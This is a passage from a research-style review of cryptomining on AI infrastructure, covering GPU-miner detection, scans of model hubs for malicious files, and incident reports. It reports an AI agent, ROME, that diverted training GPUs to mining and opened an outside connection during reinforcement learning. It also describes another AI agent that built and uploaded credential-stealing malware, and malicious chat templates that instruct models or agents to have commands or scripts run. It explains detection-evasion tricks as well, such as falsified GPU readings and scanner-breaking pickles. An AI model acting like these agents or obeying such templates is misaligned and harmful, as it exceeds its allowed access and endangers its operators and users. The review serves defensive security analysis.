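Szabo and Hadad are right that an alarm for high utilisation is nearly useless on an AI server, because it goes off during legitimate work. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a model can already keep utilisation at 100%, and adding a miner can't push it higher.

Running on a GPU used for machine learning doesn't necessarily conceal a miner. A separate miner that takes over a GPU differs from training in its steadiness, memory use and data transfer, and software can detect the combination in seconds. A miner that takes much of the GPU's capacity while a model is running slows the model down, and raises power use unless the GPU is already near its limit. The case for concealment is strongest when a miner takes a small share of a GPU whose normal work is irregular. Tanana was unsure in 2024 whether a detector could find a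 miner running beside an AI training process, and the later experiments haven't tested a miner that takes a small share of an irregularly used GPU.

An operator has a better chance of detecting mining by comparing each job with its own history. If a model has always drawn 200 watts while answering 50 requests a second, it is suspicious if it starts drawing 300 watts for the same work, whatever its utilisation. Someone has to keep watching the readings, and Puspa and Chowdhury say operators often lack access to them on working systems. Some mining programs stop when the user opens Windows Task Manager, and attackers in real incidents have hidden their GPU use from monitoring tools.

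Other detectors don't depend on GPU load. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looks for miners on rented Linux cloud machines and is designed to keep monitoring overhead low. Xi, Fu and colleagues (2025) look for mining in network traffic with *MineShark*. They say fixed rules struggle with new and encrypted connections. Network monitoring could be especially useful against a miner built into a real model, because the miner would still need to contact a pool.

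## Measurements of model hubs: how often malicious files appear

Tests of scanners and GPU monitors use attacks that researchers chose. Several teams have searched model hubs for malicious files to learn what people upload, and they found very few. The largest search that covered pickle files found about one malicious model in 8,000. Only one of the documented cases involves a cryptominer, and loading that model didn't start the miner.

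### Three large scans

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a detector that ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Hugging Face listed 760,999 models in July 2024, and 705,991 were left to analyze after excluding those with restricted access. MalHug searched pickles and Lambda layers for risky functions, decompiled the code it found and traced what the code did with its data. For example, code that reads a machine's settings and sends them to an outside server probably steals information. The researchers also reviewed the results by hand.

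They found 91 malicious models, or one in 7,758 repositories. Pickle and related formats accounted for 76 of them, and Lambda layers for the other 15. Excluding the 133,058 empty repositories, the rate was about one in 6,300.

A risky function alone is weak evidence that a model is malicious. Python's `getattr` appeared 3,775 times in the models, and Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it. Lambda layers were much stronger evidence. MalHug found 72 of them on a hub with 17,739 Keras models, and 15 models used one maliciously. If each layer came from a different model, about one in five models with a Lambda layer was malicious, and flagging them all would have raised 57 false alarms.

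ModelTracer, the dynamic scanner described earlier, found 14 malicious files among 12,973, or about one in 930. This is eight times MalHug's rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because ModelTracer's rate is per file and MalHug's is per repository, which can hold many files. It's also unclear how the researchers chose the 12,973 files.

The two studies may also have found some of the same files, so adding their counts could count those files twice. According to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, nine of the 14 files contained the same script for opening a reverse shell, with different addresses. Zhao and colleagues reproduce a nearly identical script from a user called star23, who had uploaded ten malicious models. One person may have uploaded many of the files that each study found.

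The most recent and largest scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, for a security project called Malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that it found five malicious models, all in the GGUF format, with 2,428 downloads in total.

At MalHug's rate, a hub of that size would contain about 420 malicious models. The low count probably reflects what Düzgün was looking for more than a safer hub. The report covers malicious chat templates, which format a conversation for the model, and programs hidden in GGUF files. The tool released with it checks for those two things, so the scan appears not to have inspected pickles. In *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Faisal (2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, a fairer denominator.

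| Scan | What it examined | Malicious | Rate | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | 705,991 model repositories | 91 | 1 in 7,758 | Restricted models, Python files stored beside a model, dangerous functions not on its list |
| ModelTracer, 2024 | 12,973 model files | 14 | 1 in 927 | Code that waits for a certain date or machine |
| Malspark, 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 5 | 1 in 45,262 | Probably every malicious pickle and Lambda layer |

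Zhao and colleagues describe how MalHug read Keras's older H5 files and TensorFlow's SavedModels, but not the newer .keras archives. MalHug also used Fickling and ModelScan to pick out suspicious files, so it probably missed some pickles that those tools couldn't read.

### Suspicious models and malicious ones

Security companies often report much larger numbers because they count warnings. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. That rate is about 100 times MalHug's, but an issue may be only a harmless use of `getattr`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar Protect AI total, 4.47 million, as a count of model versions, so the four million may include some models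 more than once.

A model that runs hidden code may be an experiment rather than an attack. In 2024 JFrog counted about 100 such models on Hugging Face and judged only ten of them truly malicious. Zhao and colleagues also classified some of their finds as proofs of concept that did no direct harm. The five mild payloads that ModelTracer found, one of which just printed "pwnd!", also look like experiments.

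Deciding which files are experiments takes judgement. In Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), JFrog's researchers say that fellow researchers who upload test payloads usually demonstrate a flaw without causing harm, whereas a reverse shell exposes whoever loads the model. Star23 had labelled the ten models "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but their code connected to outside servers. Zhao and colleagues were right to count them as malicious, because a warning on a web page doesn't protect someone whose software downloads models automatically.

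Malicious models are rare even though they are easy to make. The ModelTracer study took files from popular repositories and tried to add code that wrote "HACKED" to a text file. Among files that used pickle or a closely related format, this worked in 8,190 of 8,604 cases (95%), and most of the failures were due to missing software libraries. The study's overall figure is higher, at 96%, but it includes ONNX files, where the victim would have to run the added code separately.

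### Custom code on five hubs

The three scans mostly left out the Python files that some repositories include alongside a model. A library may run these files while loading the model if the user has turned on trust_remote_code or a similar setting. Siddiq and colleagues searched five hubs for repositories with such files, using tags and typical file names. They then scanned the code with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, which check for security weaknesses, and YARA, which checks for patterns associated with known malware.

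The last four columns of the table show the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool found something.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
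| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 75.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% | 11.5% |

The five hubs have 46,097 repositories with custom code in total, which Siddiq and colleagues round to about 45,000. Some are probably copies, because OpenCSG added a feature in 2024 for importing repositories from other hubs. People created fewer than 100 repositories with custom code a month on Hugging Face in late 2022, and 4,898 in April 2025. Almost two-thirds of all Hugging Face repositories with custom code are for generating text.

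Many Python files in a repository have nothing to do with loading the model, so the researchers traced which files the loading process could reach and analyzed only those. This reduced the collection from 128,487 files to 67,009. The tracing may have missed some files because Python programs can choose what to import while they run.

### What the code analysis found

Most of the individual warnings behind the percentages in the table are minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's warnings were about assert statements, which stop a program if an assumption turns out to be false. Over 98% of CodeQL's warnings were about timing attacks, in which an attacker guesses a secret by measuring how long a program takes to check it. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the timing-attack warnings as a sign of careless handling of secrets. But CodeQL may have misclassified ordinary variables as secrets, because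 code for language models is full of variables called "token" and "key" that have nothing to do with passwords.

On Hugging Face, 65% of the weaknesses Semgrep classified involved unsafe deserialisation, mostly with pickle, and another 19% involved running text as code. These weaknesses are not attacks, but they allow a repository that stores its weights as safetensors to still open a pickle through its custom code.

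YARA was the only one of the four tools that scanned for malware, and it found no clear example. On Hugging Face, 83% of its matches were for a 3D design file format. Many of the others were for references to virtual machines, which malware sometimes checks for to avoid being studied. Siddiq and colleagues caution that these matches aren't confirmed malware, although they call them malicious code in their conclusion.

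The researchers also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, none of which found anything in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because those tools mainly examine model files rather than Python source. The study therefore measures how many repositories include code that runs during loading, but not how many include malicious code.

### What the hubs do, and what developers believe

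Siddiq and colleagues compared the protections that each hub documented as of October 2025.

| Hub | Who can publish | Automatic malware scanning | Warnings about custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone | Several scanners, on every upload | Banners, file labels and documentation |
| OpenCSG | Anyone | None documented | None documented |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented | Only after download |
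| OpenMMLab | Contributors, after maintainers review the code | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None documented | A prompt before loading |

Hugging Face has by far the most protections, but its "verified" badge confirms an organisation's identity and doesn't mean that anyone has checked its models. None of the five hubs isolates custom code while it runs. OpenMMLab's human review could catch things that a scanner misses, but it would be hard to do on a hub with two million models.

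To find out what developers think, the researchers searched forums, GitHub and Stack Overflow for trust_remote_code and trust_repo, PyTorch Hub's equivalent. They kept 612 relevant discussions and sorted them by topic. Two researchers did the initial filtering separately and agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a more senior colleague settled the differences.

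Many developers just wanted their model to work, and complained that the setting had no effect when they loaded a model indirectly, that a new version of a library had broken it, or that a cloud service wouldn't allow custom code. Some asked maintainers to add the model's code to the official library so they wouldn't need the setting. Others refused to turn it on, or couldn't because a public leaderboard banned it. Some of them copied the repository and edited the files themselves, which left them with code that nobody else maintained.

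Some misunderstandings were dangerous. Many users thought the setting only allowed the library to read information about the model, when it lets the repository run any Python code. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of a repository, which doesn't make the code in that version safe. The discussions can't show how common these beliefs are, because people who use the setting without trouble rarely write about it.

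### What attackers put in model files

The security company ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face in early 2025 and called the technique used in them nullifAI. Each model opened a reverse shell, with separate code for Windows and other systems. Help Net Security estimated from screenshots that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months.

The pickles were deliberately broken at a point after the malicious instructions. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs explains that PickleScan checked whether a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it reported an error and missed an attack that Python would still have run.

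The files also used a different compression format from normal PyTorch files, which Zanki thought was probably why PickleScan hadn't flagged them. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them, so few people are likely to have run the code by accident. Zanki thought the models looked more like a test of a new technique than an active attack. After ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, Hugging Face removed them and improved PickleScan's handling of broken files.

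The files in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* look more like a working attack. A Hugging Face account had uploaded several PyTorch files that downloaded and ran other programs when loaded. Two were only 495 bytes, far too small to contain a useful model. A third fetched a Linux program from the same repository. That program connected the machine to VShell, a remote-control system designed for authorised security tests but also used by criminals. Hugging Face was already warning users about the files when Rapid7 examined them, and Rapid7 reports no victims.

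This is very similar to Szabo and Hadad's demonstration. To mine cryptocurrency, an attacker would only have to change which program the command downloads.

In November 2026 JFrog reported a campaign that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, published a fake version of a Llama language model on 24 November. The repository could run code in several ways, because it contained malicious Python files, two malicious pickles and a malicious chat template. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine it ran on and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository.

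Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its OpenAI key and database password. JFrog used this data to identify what had created the model, but not who was directing it. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model that contained only code, with no weights or pickles, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day.

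PyTorch's default loader would have blocked the malicious pickles, and the Python files needed trust_remote_code to run. But a server that can contact only Hugging Face would still have been exposed, because the campaign used the hub to deliver the code and to collect the stolen data. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### Has any malicious model file carried a miner?

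Two of the five models in the Malspark scan, both from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows program named ollie attached after the weights. This attack works very differently from the demonstration. Programs that run GGUF models ignore anything stored after the weights, so the models worked normally. Ollie can steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. According to a Russian news article, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), it also mines Monero when the computer is idle.

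The chat template contains an instruction for the model to begin each answer with a command, and ollie starts only if the user copies and runs that command, not when the user loads the model or chats with it. The case shows that a model file can carry a mining program, but not that loading one has ever started a miner on a victim's machine.

The article also doesn't support the claim that a miner can hide behind heavy GPU work, because Ollie avoids attention by waiting until nobody is using the computer. Ollie mines Monero, which CPUs mine more efficiently than GPUs, and the article doesn't specify which processor it uses.

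| Payload | Documented examples | Started by loading the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tests | Five of ModelTracer's 14 files | Yes |
| Reverse shells | The other nine; star23's ten models; the two nullifAI models | Yes |
| Credential theft | The AI agent's two fake models | Yes, with unsafe settings |
| Remote access | Rapid7's PyTorch files | Yes |
| Remote access | Mir2k's two models | No, the user had to run a command |
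| Mining | The same two Mir2k models | No, the user had to run a command |

None of the pickles or Lambda layers described here is known to have mined cryptocurrency. MalHug's rules covered cryptojacking, but Zhao and colleagues don't name mining among the main behaviours. In May 2026, Ali found a pickle that gathered information about the machine, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers, but *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) doesn't mention a miner. This evidence comes from published cases and a few large scans, so it doesn't rule out miners in files that researchers missed or never wrote about.

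Researchers could also find a malicious file without learning that it leads to a miner. If a pickle only contains a command to download a second program, they have to obtain that program to know what it does, and the attacker may already have removed it. For example, the other three models in the Malspark scan, from an account called timdedid, had chat templates with instructions for AI agents to download and run a script, but nobody could establish what the script did.

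Someone with remote access to a machine can also install a miner later. Palo Alto Networks found an example of this in Blitz, Windows malware whose developer stored files on Hugging Face Spaces, a service for hosting applications. A Monero miner followed Blitz, but Blitz spread through cheating tools for video games, not through models.

### Why downloads are not victims

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that figure counts downloads, and Düzgün explains in the text that one person can download a model several times. Many people who downloaded a model will not have run the malicious code. The two Mir2k models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), and their chat templates didn't contain the malicious instruction until 26 November. People with earlier copies had ollie on their disks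 but never saw the command that starts it. Ollie also runs only on Windows.

Attackers may inflate download counts to make a model look popular. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reported suspicions that the attackers had inflated both numbers.

A hub's count can also be too low, because it leaves out copies elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid files on Ollama, another service for sharing models, with 173 downloads. It was still available there on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. By then the Hugging Face total had risen to 2,807, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* by the Hong Kong journalist 黃. Disabling a repository also doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

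The attacker's own records would be better evidence than download counts, which can't show whether a campaign had victims. In the AI agent's campaign, JFrog checked the repositories meant to receive any stolen data and found them empty, which is a good reason to believe that the campaign had no victims.

### Malicious files that scans don't count

If a scanner finds *F* malicious files and misses a share *m* of them, the true number is

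*N* = *F* / (1 − *m*).

MalHug found 91 malicious models. If it missed 8.4% of those present, as ModelScan did in Qin and colleagues' test, the total would be about 99, and if it missed 90%, the total would be 910. Nobody knows the actual miss rate, *m*, because the usual test collections leave out files that earlier scanners missed. A rate near 90% is plausible for attackers who test their files against scanners first, but most of the attackers caught so far don't seem to have run such tests.

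Some malicious files get past the scanners at first. In March 2026, somebody uploaded a pickle file that was disguised as the popular language model Qwen2 and opened a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads when a researcher found it three days later. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that the hub's scanners had either found no issue or not yet examined the file.

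Single-day scans of a hub also miss malicious files that were taken down earlier. The average number of malicious models online equals the number uploaded per day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays up. If attackers uploaded 30 a month and the hub removed each after one day, a scan would find about one, even though attackers had uploaded 360 over the year. If each stayed up for eight months, as the nullifAI models apparently did, about 240 would be online at once at the same upload rate.

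## Incident reports: mining on machines used for AI

Criminals mine cryptocurrency on machines used for AI, but no miner in the cases reported so far is known to have arrived in a model file. Most of the attackers found servers that accepted commands from anyone on the internet. One attacker tampered with a software package, and in another case an AI agent began mining during its training.

The table compares the six best-documented cases. Ray is an open-source program that divides AI work among a group of machines, called a cluster. ComfyUI generates images with AI models, and Ultralytics publishes the Python package that runs YOLO image-recognition models. An AI gateway is a server that passes an organisation's requests to language models and controls who can use those models.

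| Case | Date | Way in | Hardware | How long it ran | How it came to light | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay | Reported March 2024 | Ray clusters open to the internet | Mostly machines with GPUs | First known miner dates from 21 February 2024 | Security researchers examined open clusters | Not given |
| Ultralytics | 4–7 December 2024 | Tampered Python package | Mixed; GPU mining not reported | First bad version available for 12 hours; time on each machine not given | CPU spikes and mismatched code | Not given |
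| ShadowRay 2.0 | Reported November 2025 | Ray clusters open to the internet | CPUs and A100 GPUs | Possibly since September 2024 | Security researchers examined open clusters | Not given |
| Alibaba-linked agent | Not given; paper from December 2025 | The agent's own actions | Training GPUs, number not given | Not given | Cloud firewall alert | Higher costs, no figure |
| ComfyUI botnet | March–April 2026 | ComfyUI servers without a password | CPUs and GPUs, models not given | Time on each machine not given | Researchers found the attacker's files | Not given |
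| AI gateway | 12 June 2026 | Unconfirmed, perhaps a remote login | One cloud machine, no GPU mentioned | Not given | Connections to a mining pool | Not given |

### Ray clusters open to anyone

Ray accepts jobs over the network and runs their code without checking who sent them. Anyscale, which develops Ray, considers this a feature and expects users to keep their clusters on a private network. The behavior is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale disputes the entry. Oligo Security pointed out that many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so a company could scan its software and get no warning. Some popular installation templates also made Ray's control page reachable from outside the network.

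In March 2024 Oligo reported finding hundreds of hacked clusters, many of them with miners, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. It said the attackers had had at least seven months to use the hardware, counting from the earliest break-in it found, on 5 September 2023. The first miner it noticed dates from 21 February 2024, about a month before the report, so the evidence for seven months of access is much better than for seven months of mining. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, also starts the campaign in September 2023, but it relies on security researchers' findings and isn't independent confirmation.

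Oligo also estimated that the machines and computing power attackers might have reached were worth almost a billion dollars. The figure does not measure anyone's losses.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a later report for Oligo, describes a second campaign by different attackers who used the same opening. The attack spread by itself because each hacked cluster searched for others. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. But CyberScoop's *Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation* notes that researchers had confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or hacked, and that some were decoys researchers had set up to attract attackers.

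To avoid attention, the 2025 attackers limited their CPU use to about 60% and gave their miners the names of ordinary system services. Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that the attackers hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. On one cluster of A100s, Ray's control page showed 0% GPU utilisation while programs occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory.

This supports part of Szabo and Hadad's argument that GPU miners are hard to notice, since an owner who relied on Ray's control page would have seen nothing wrong. However, the GPU looked idle, so heavy AI work wasn't concealing the miner. The reading is also weaker evidence of a hidden miner than Lumelsky and Elbaz suggest, because an AI model waiting for its next request can also fill memory at 0% utilisation. One of the miners they list is the standard Linux version of XMRig, which doesn't use NVIDIA GPUs without an extra plugin. The evidence for GPU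 mining is stronger in the campaign's second phase, when the attackers added Rigel, a miner made for GPUs.

The attackers weren't always careful either. Several clusters ran at 99% or 100% CPU, and anyone who opened Ray's job history page could have found the commands the attackers had sent.

A more thorough attempt at concealment followed in November 2026. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes attackers who again got in through an exposed part of Ray. They installed a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's activity) and an altered copy of NVIDIA's management library. The attack falsified the library's readings, which detectors such as Rahman and Tajdari's rely on. A power meter or a record of network connections kept outside the machine would still be accurate.

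### Image generators and AI gateways

On 12 March 2026, Censys found a folder of tools that the attacker behind the ComfyUI botnet had left open on a server, according to its report *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet*. ComfyUI lets users install extensions, some of which run any Python code a user types in. This may be acceptable on a home computer, but on an internet server without a password it lets any visitor run code.

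Censys found just over 1,000 ComfyUI servers exposed to the internet, not all of which had been hacked. The attacker's scanning program searched the address ranges of large cloud companies. In one round, it checked about 6,400 addresses, found 624 ComfyUI servers, rated 214 vulnerable and recorded 97 successful attacks. The figures for that round come from the attacker's own logs and may be too high. When Censys checked some of the servers listed as vulnerable, many were open, but others required a login.

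This attacker used XMRig to mine Monero on the CPU and lolMiner to mine Conflux on the GPU. In April the attacker released a version that reserved each NVIDIA GPU for a single program, to keep out rival miners. This could also stop the owner from generating images, which would give them a good reason to investigate.

The AI gateway case is much smaller. Darktrace, a British security company, saw one machine on Amazon's cloud download a file from a server that appeared to host XMRig, then connect repeatedly to a mining pool a few minutes later. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, which reproduces Darktrace's account, states in its introduction that the attacker guessed a password to get in. But Darktrace itself saw many remote login attempts and couldn't tell whether any had succeeded, and it had no records from inside the machine to show how the miner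 started.

The machine ran LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, and had access to language models hosted by Amazon. A gateway forwards requests to models running elsewhere and doesn't need a GPU of its own, so this case is poor evidence about GPU mining. Sean Malone of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityBuzz that, without the AI branding, the incident fit a pattern the industry had been watching "since at least 2018" (*Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack*).

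Other attackers have targeted the same kind of software on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes PoeLLM, malware that finds its control server's address in the words of a poem. It has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026. Most appear to run LiteLLM or Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, but hundreds run software unrelated to AI, such as a PDF converter. Gund and Maniath's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026), a report for Microsoft, also lists mining among the results of attacks on LiteLLM gateways. Gould's *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (March 2025) describes similar attacks on Jupyter, the notebook software in which many researchers write and run Python.

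### The tampered Ultralytics packages

In December 2024 an attacker got malicious code into four versions of the Ultralytics package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, where most people get the package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker tampered with the automated system that built the first two versions, and used an old access token that Ultralytics had never cancelled for the other two.

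Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, gives the times from PyPI's logs. The first bad version was available for a little over 12 hours, from the evening of 4 December to the next morning, and the second for one hour. According to ReversingLabs, the developers meant the second version to be the safe replacement, but they hadn't found the source of the problem, and the new version contained the same malicious code. The last two bad versions appeared on 7 December.

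The first two versions also had valid digital attestations, which are signed records of where a package came from. These correctly showed that the packages came from Ultralytics' build system, but as with signed model files, that didn't make them safe.

One user reported that the CPU spiked to 100% after an update, and others found that the code on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub. Some users of Google Colab, which runs notebooks on Google's machines, learned of the attack when Google banned them for suspected abuse.

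*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually direct evidence of where the package ran. The third malicious version didn't mine, but sent information about each machine to a web page that the researchers could read. In 43 seconds, the page recorded about 50 runs on Linux. Of these, 44 were on GitHub's automated build and test service, four on Amazon's machine-learning service and two on Colab machines with GPUs. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many copies of the miner ended up on short-lived test machines, where they would have earned very little.

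### An agent that mined during training

*Let It Flow*, a paper on an AI agent called ROME, describes a case with no outside attacker. The developers were training ROME on Alibaba Cloud with reinforcement learning, which has a model try many approaches to a task and strengthens those that score well. ROME could run code and use other software tools in its tasks.

According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like cryptomining. The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring, and the firewall's timestamps matched periods in the training logs when the agent was running code.

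The developers concluded that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining and had opened a connection from a training server to an outside address. Neither was part of an assigned task. The developers say the mining raised their costs, but don't give the number of GPUs, the currency, the duration or the amount.

The match between the firewall's records and the agent's logs is good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but weaker evidence of why. The developers describe the mining as a side effect of training an agent to use tools, but they don't report an experiment that tests this explanation. The case shows that network activity can be the first sign of a miner on training GPUs. The developers note that their training curves, which track how well a model is learning, did not alert them.

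### How the miners got in

Exposed services suit an attacker who wants many machines quickly. A scanning program can find and attack them immediately, without the owner doing anything. Someone who puts a miner in a model file has to wait for people to find the model, download it and load it with settings that let the code run. The ComfyUI attacker had 97 successes in one round of scanning, which would be hard to match with model files.

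The Ultralytics incident comes closest to the model-file attack, although the malicious code was in the package and the model files were clean. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) records that the miner started when a user's program created a YOLO model, so the model could easily have seemed responsible. Hugging Face's scanners were also flagging several Ultralytics models as malicious, but Schulz and colleagues examined the warnings and found only the familiar false alarms about `getattr`.

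On the hacked Ray clusters, Oligo found Hugging Face access tokens that would have let an attacker replace a company's published models with malicious ones. Oligo presents this as a risk and doesn't report that anyone did it.

The lack of reported model-file cases also partly reflects how hard they would be to find. Researchers can search the internet for open Ray or ComfyUI servers, but not for a private training machine whose owner loaded a malicious model. A company that finds a miner may never learn how it got there, as Darktrace's investigation shows. Exposed services are probably the more common route, but the lack of reported cases doesn't show that nobody has used a model file.

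### What gave the miners away

| Sign | Cases in which it raised the alarm |
|---|---|
| Suspicious network connections | The AI gateway; the Alibaba-linked agent |
| High CPU load | Ultralytics |
| Code that didn't match its published source | Ultralytics |
| Researchers studying open servers or attackers' own systems | Both ShadowRay campaigns; the ComfyUI botnet; PoeLLM |
| Cloud bills | None |
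| Slow jobs | None |
| GPU readings | None |

Encryption doesn't hide a miner's connections to its pool. The miner on the AI gateway used the same encrypted channel as ordinary web traffic, but Darktrace noticed the connections because of their destination and number, and because the machine had never behaved that way before.

Nobody in these cases reported discovering a miner from GPU readings, although laboratory detectors can recognise mining from such readings in seconds. This fits Szabo and Hadad's claim that few organisations monitor their GPUs. The miners on GPUs were still found, because they also needed a network connection, a running process and a way into the system. The GPU row is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two of its cases may not have involved GPU mining.

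Bills and slow jobs may be missing from the list because of who wrote the reports. A company that finds a surprising bill can remove the miner and dispute the charge with its cloud provider without publishing anything. Schulz and colleagues advised people who had installed a compromised Ultralytics version to check their cloud bills, so they evidently expected some to find charges from mining.

### What an hour of stolen GPU time is worth

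Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100 on cloud platforms at $3 to $4 an hour in late 2025, or $72 to $96 a day. What a miner earns from one is harder to pin down. In August 2024, CryptoPolitan's *Hidden crypto mining operations target GPU renters* put the income from even a top GPU at less than $1 a day, or about 4 cents an hour. On those figures the thief gets at most about 1.4 cents for every dollar of computing that the victim pays for. The two figures are more than a year apart, so this is only a rough guide. (The same article suggests that miners may be hidden in ready-made setups for rented GPUs, but its evidence is too thin to count as an incident.)

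The end of Ethereum mining in September 2022 helps explain why the income was so low. A mining network pays out a roughly fixed reward and divides it according to computing power. If the network pays *R* dollars an hour and all its miners together compute *H* hashes an hour, a GPU that computes *h* of them earns

*R* × *h* / *H*.

When Ethereum stopped paying miners, many GPU owners tried mining smaller currencies, which increased *H* without increasing *R*. Suppose a currency pays $10,000 a day to 10,000 identical GPUs, so that each earns $1. If another 90,000 join, each earns 10 cents. Owners who can't cover their electricity then switch their GPUs off, and earnings for the rest recover a little.

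Pearl may have changed the value of stolen GPU time again in 2026. Basu estimates that mining it on an H100 would earn slightly more than the GPU's rental price, though Basu's test on older GPUs earned only about 17 cents per dollar of rent. The incident reports described here name Monero, Zephyr, Zano and Conflux but not Pearl, so the higher estimate applies to what a thief might earn now, not to what these attackers earned.

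Low earnings per GPU may also be why several of these attackers did more than mine cryptocurrency. The ComfyUI attacker set up tools for turning hacked machines into relays for other people's internet traffic, possibly to sell access. The 2025 Ray attackers stole database passwords and used clusters to attack websites. A stolen password may well cost the owner more than the electricity used for mining.

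The victim's loss depends on how they pay for the hardware. One Ray cluster in the 2025 campaign would have cost over $3 million a year to rent, or about $340 an hour, and about 60% of it was running at full CPU load. If all of that load was mining, the attackers were using about $205 of computing an hour. With a fixed contract, the mining would not have raised the owner's bill, and the owner would have lost only the work that the machines could otherwise have done. If the owner's cloud account added machines automatically when demand rose, the mining could have increased the bill.

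### Who reports these incidents

Most of these reports come from security companies, which have a commercial reason to make attacks seem widespread and hard to detect. Lumelsky and Elbaz end their report by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Oligo's software, and Darktrace credits its own product with finding the miner. Their observations may still be accurate. Oligo published technical details that others can check, and GitHub confirmed to CyberScoop that it had removed accounts in response to malicious activity. The headline numbers warrant more caution, because the number of "exposed" servers and the value of the hardware are much larger than the confirmed infections and losses.

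ROME's developers and PyPI had interests too, although they weren't selling detection tools. PyPI was keen to point out that the Ultralytics attacker hadn't used a flaw in PyPI. ROME's developers had less to gain from admitting that their own agent had misused their servers, which makes their account more credible.

Incident reports include only the miners that somebody noticed, so they undercount those that are hard to detect. Suppose 100 careless miners each have a 50% chance of discovery and 100 careful ones each have a 5% chance. On average, reports would include 50 careless miners and five careful ones, so careful miners would seem to be one in 11 of the total when they are actually half. Nobody can correct for this because the real discovery rates are unknown. The SANSAR attackers' altered NVIDIA library shows that careful miners exist, but we can't estimate from one case how many others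 are still running.
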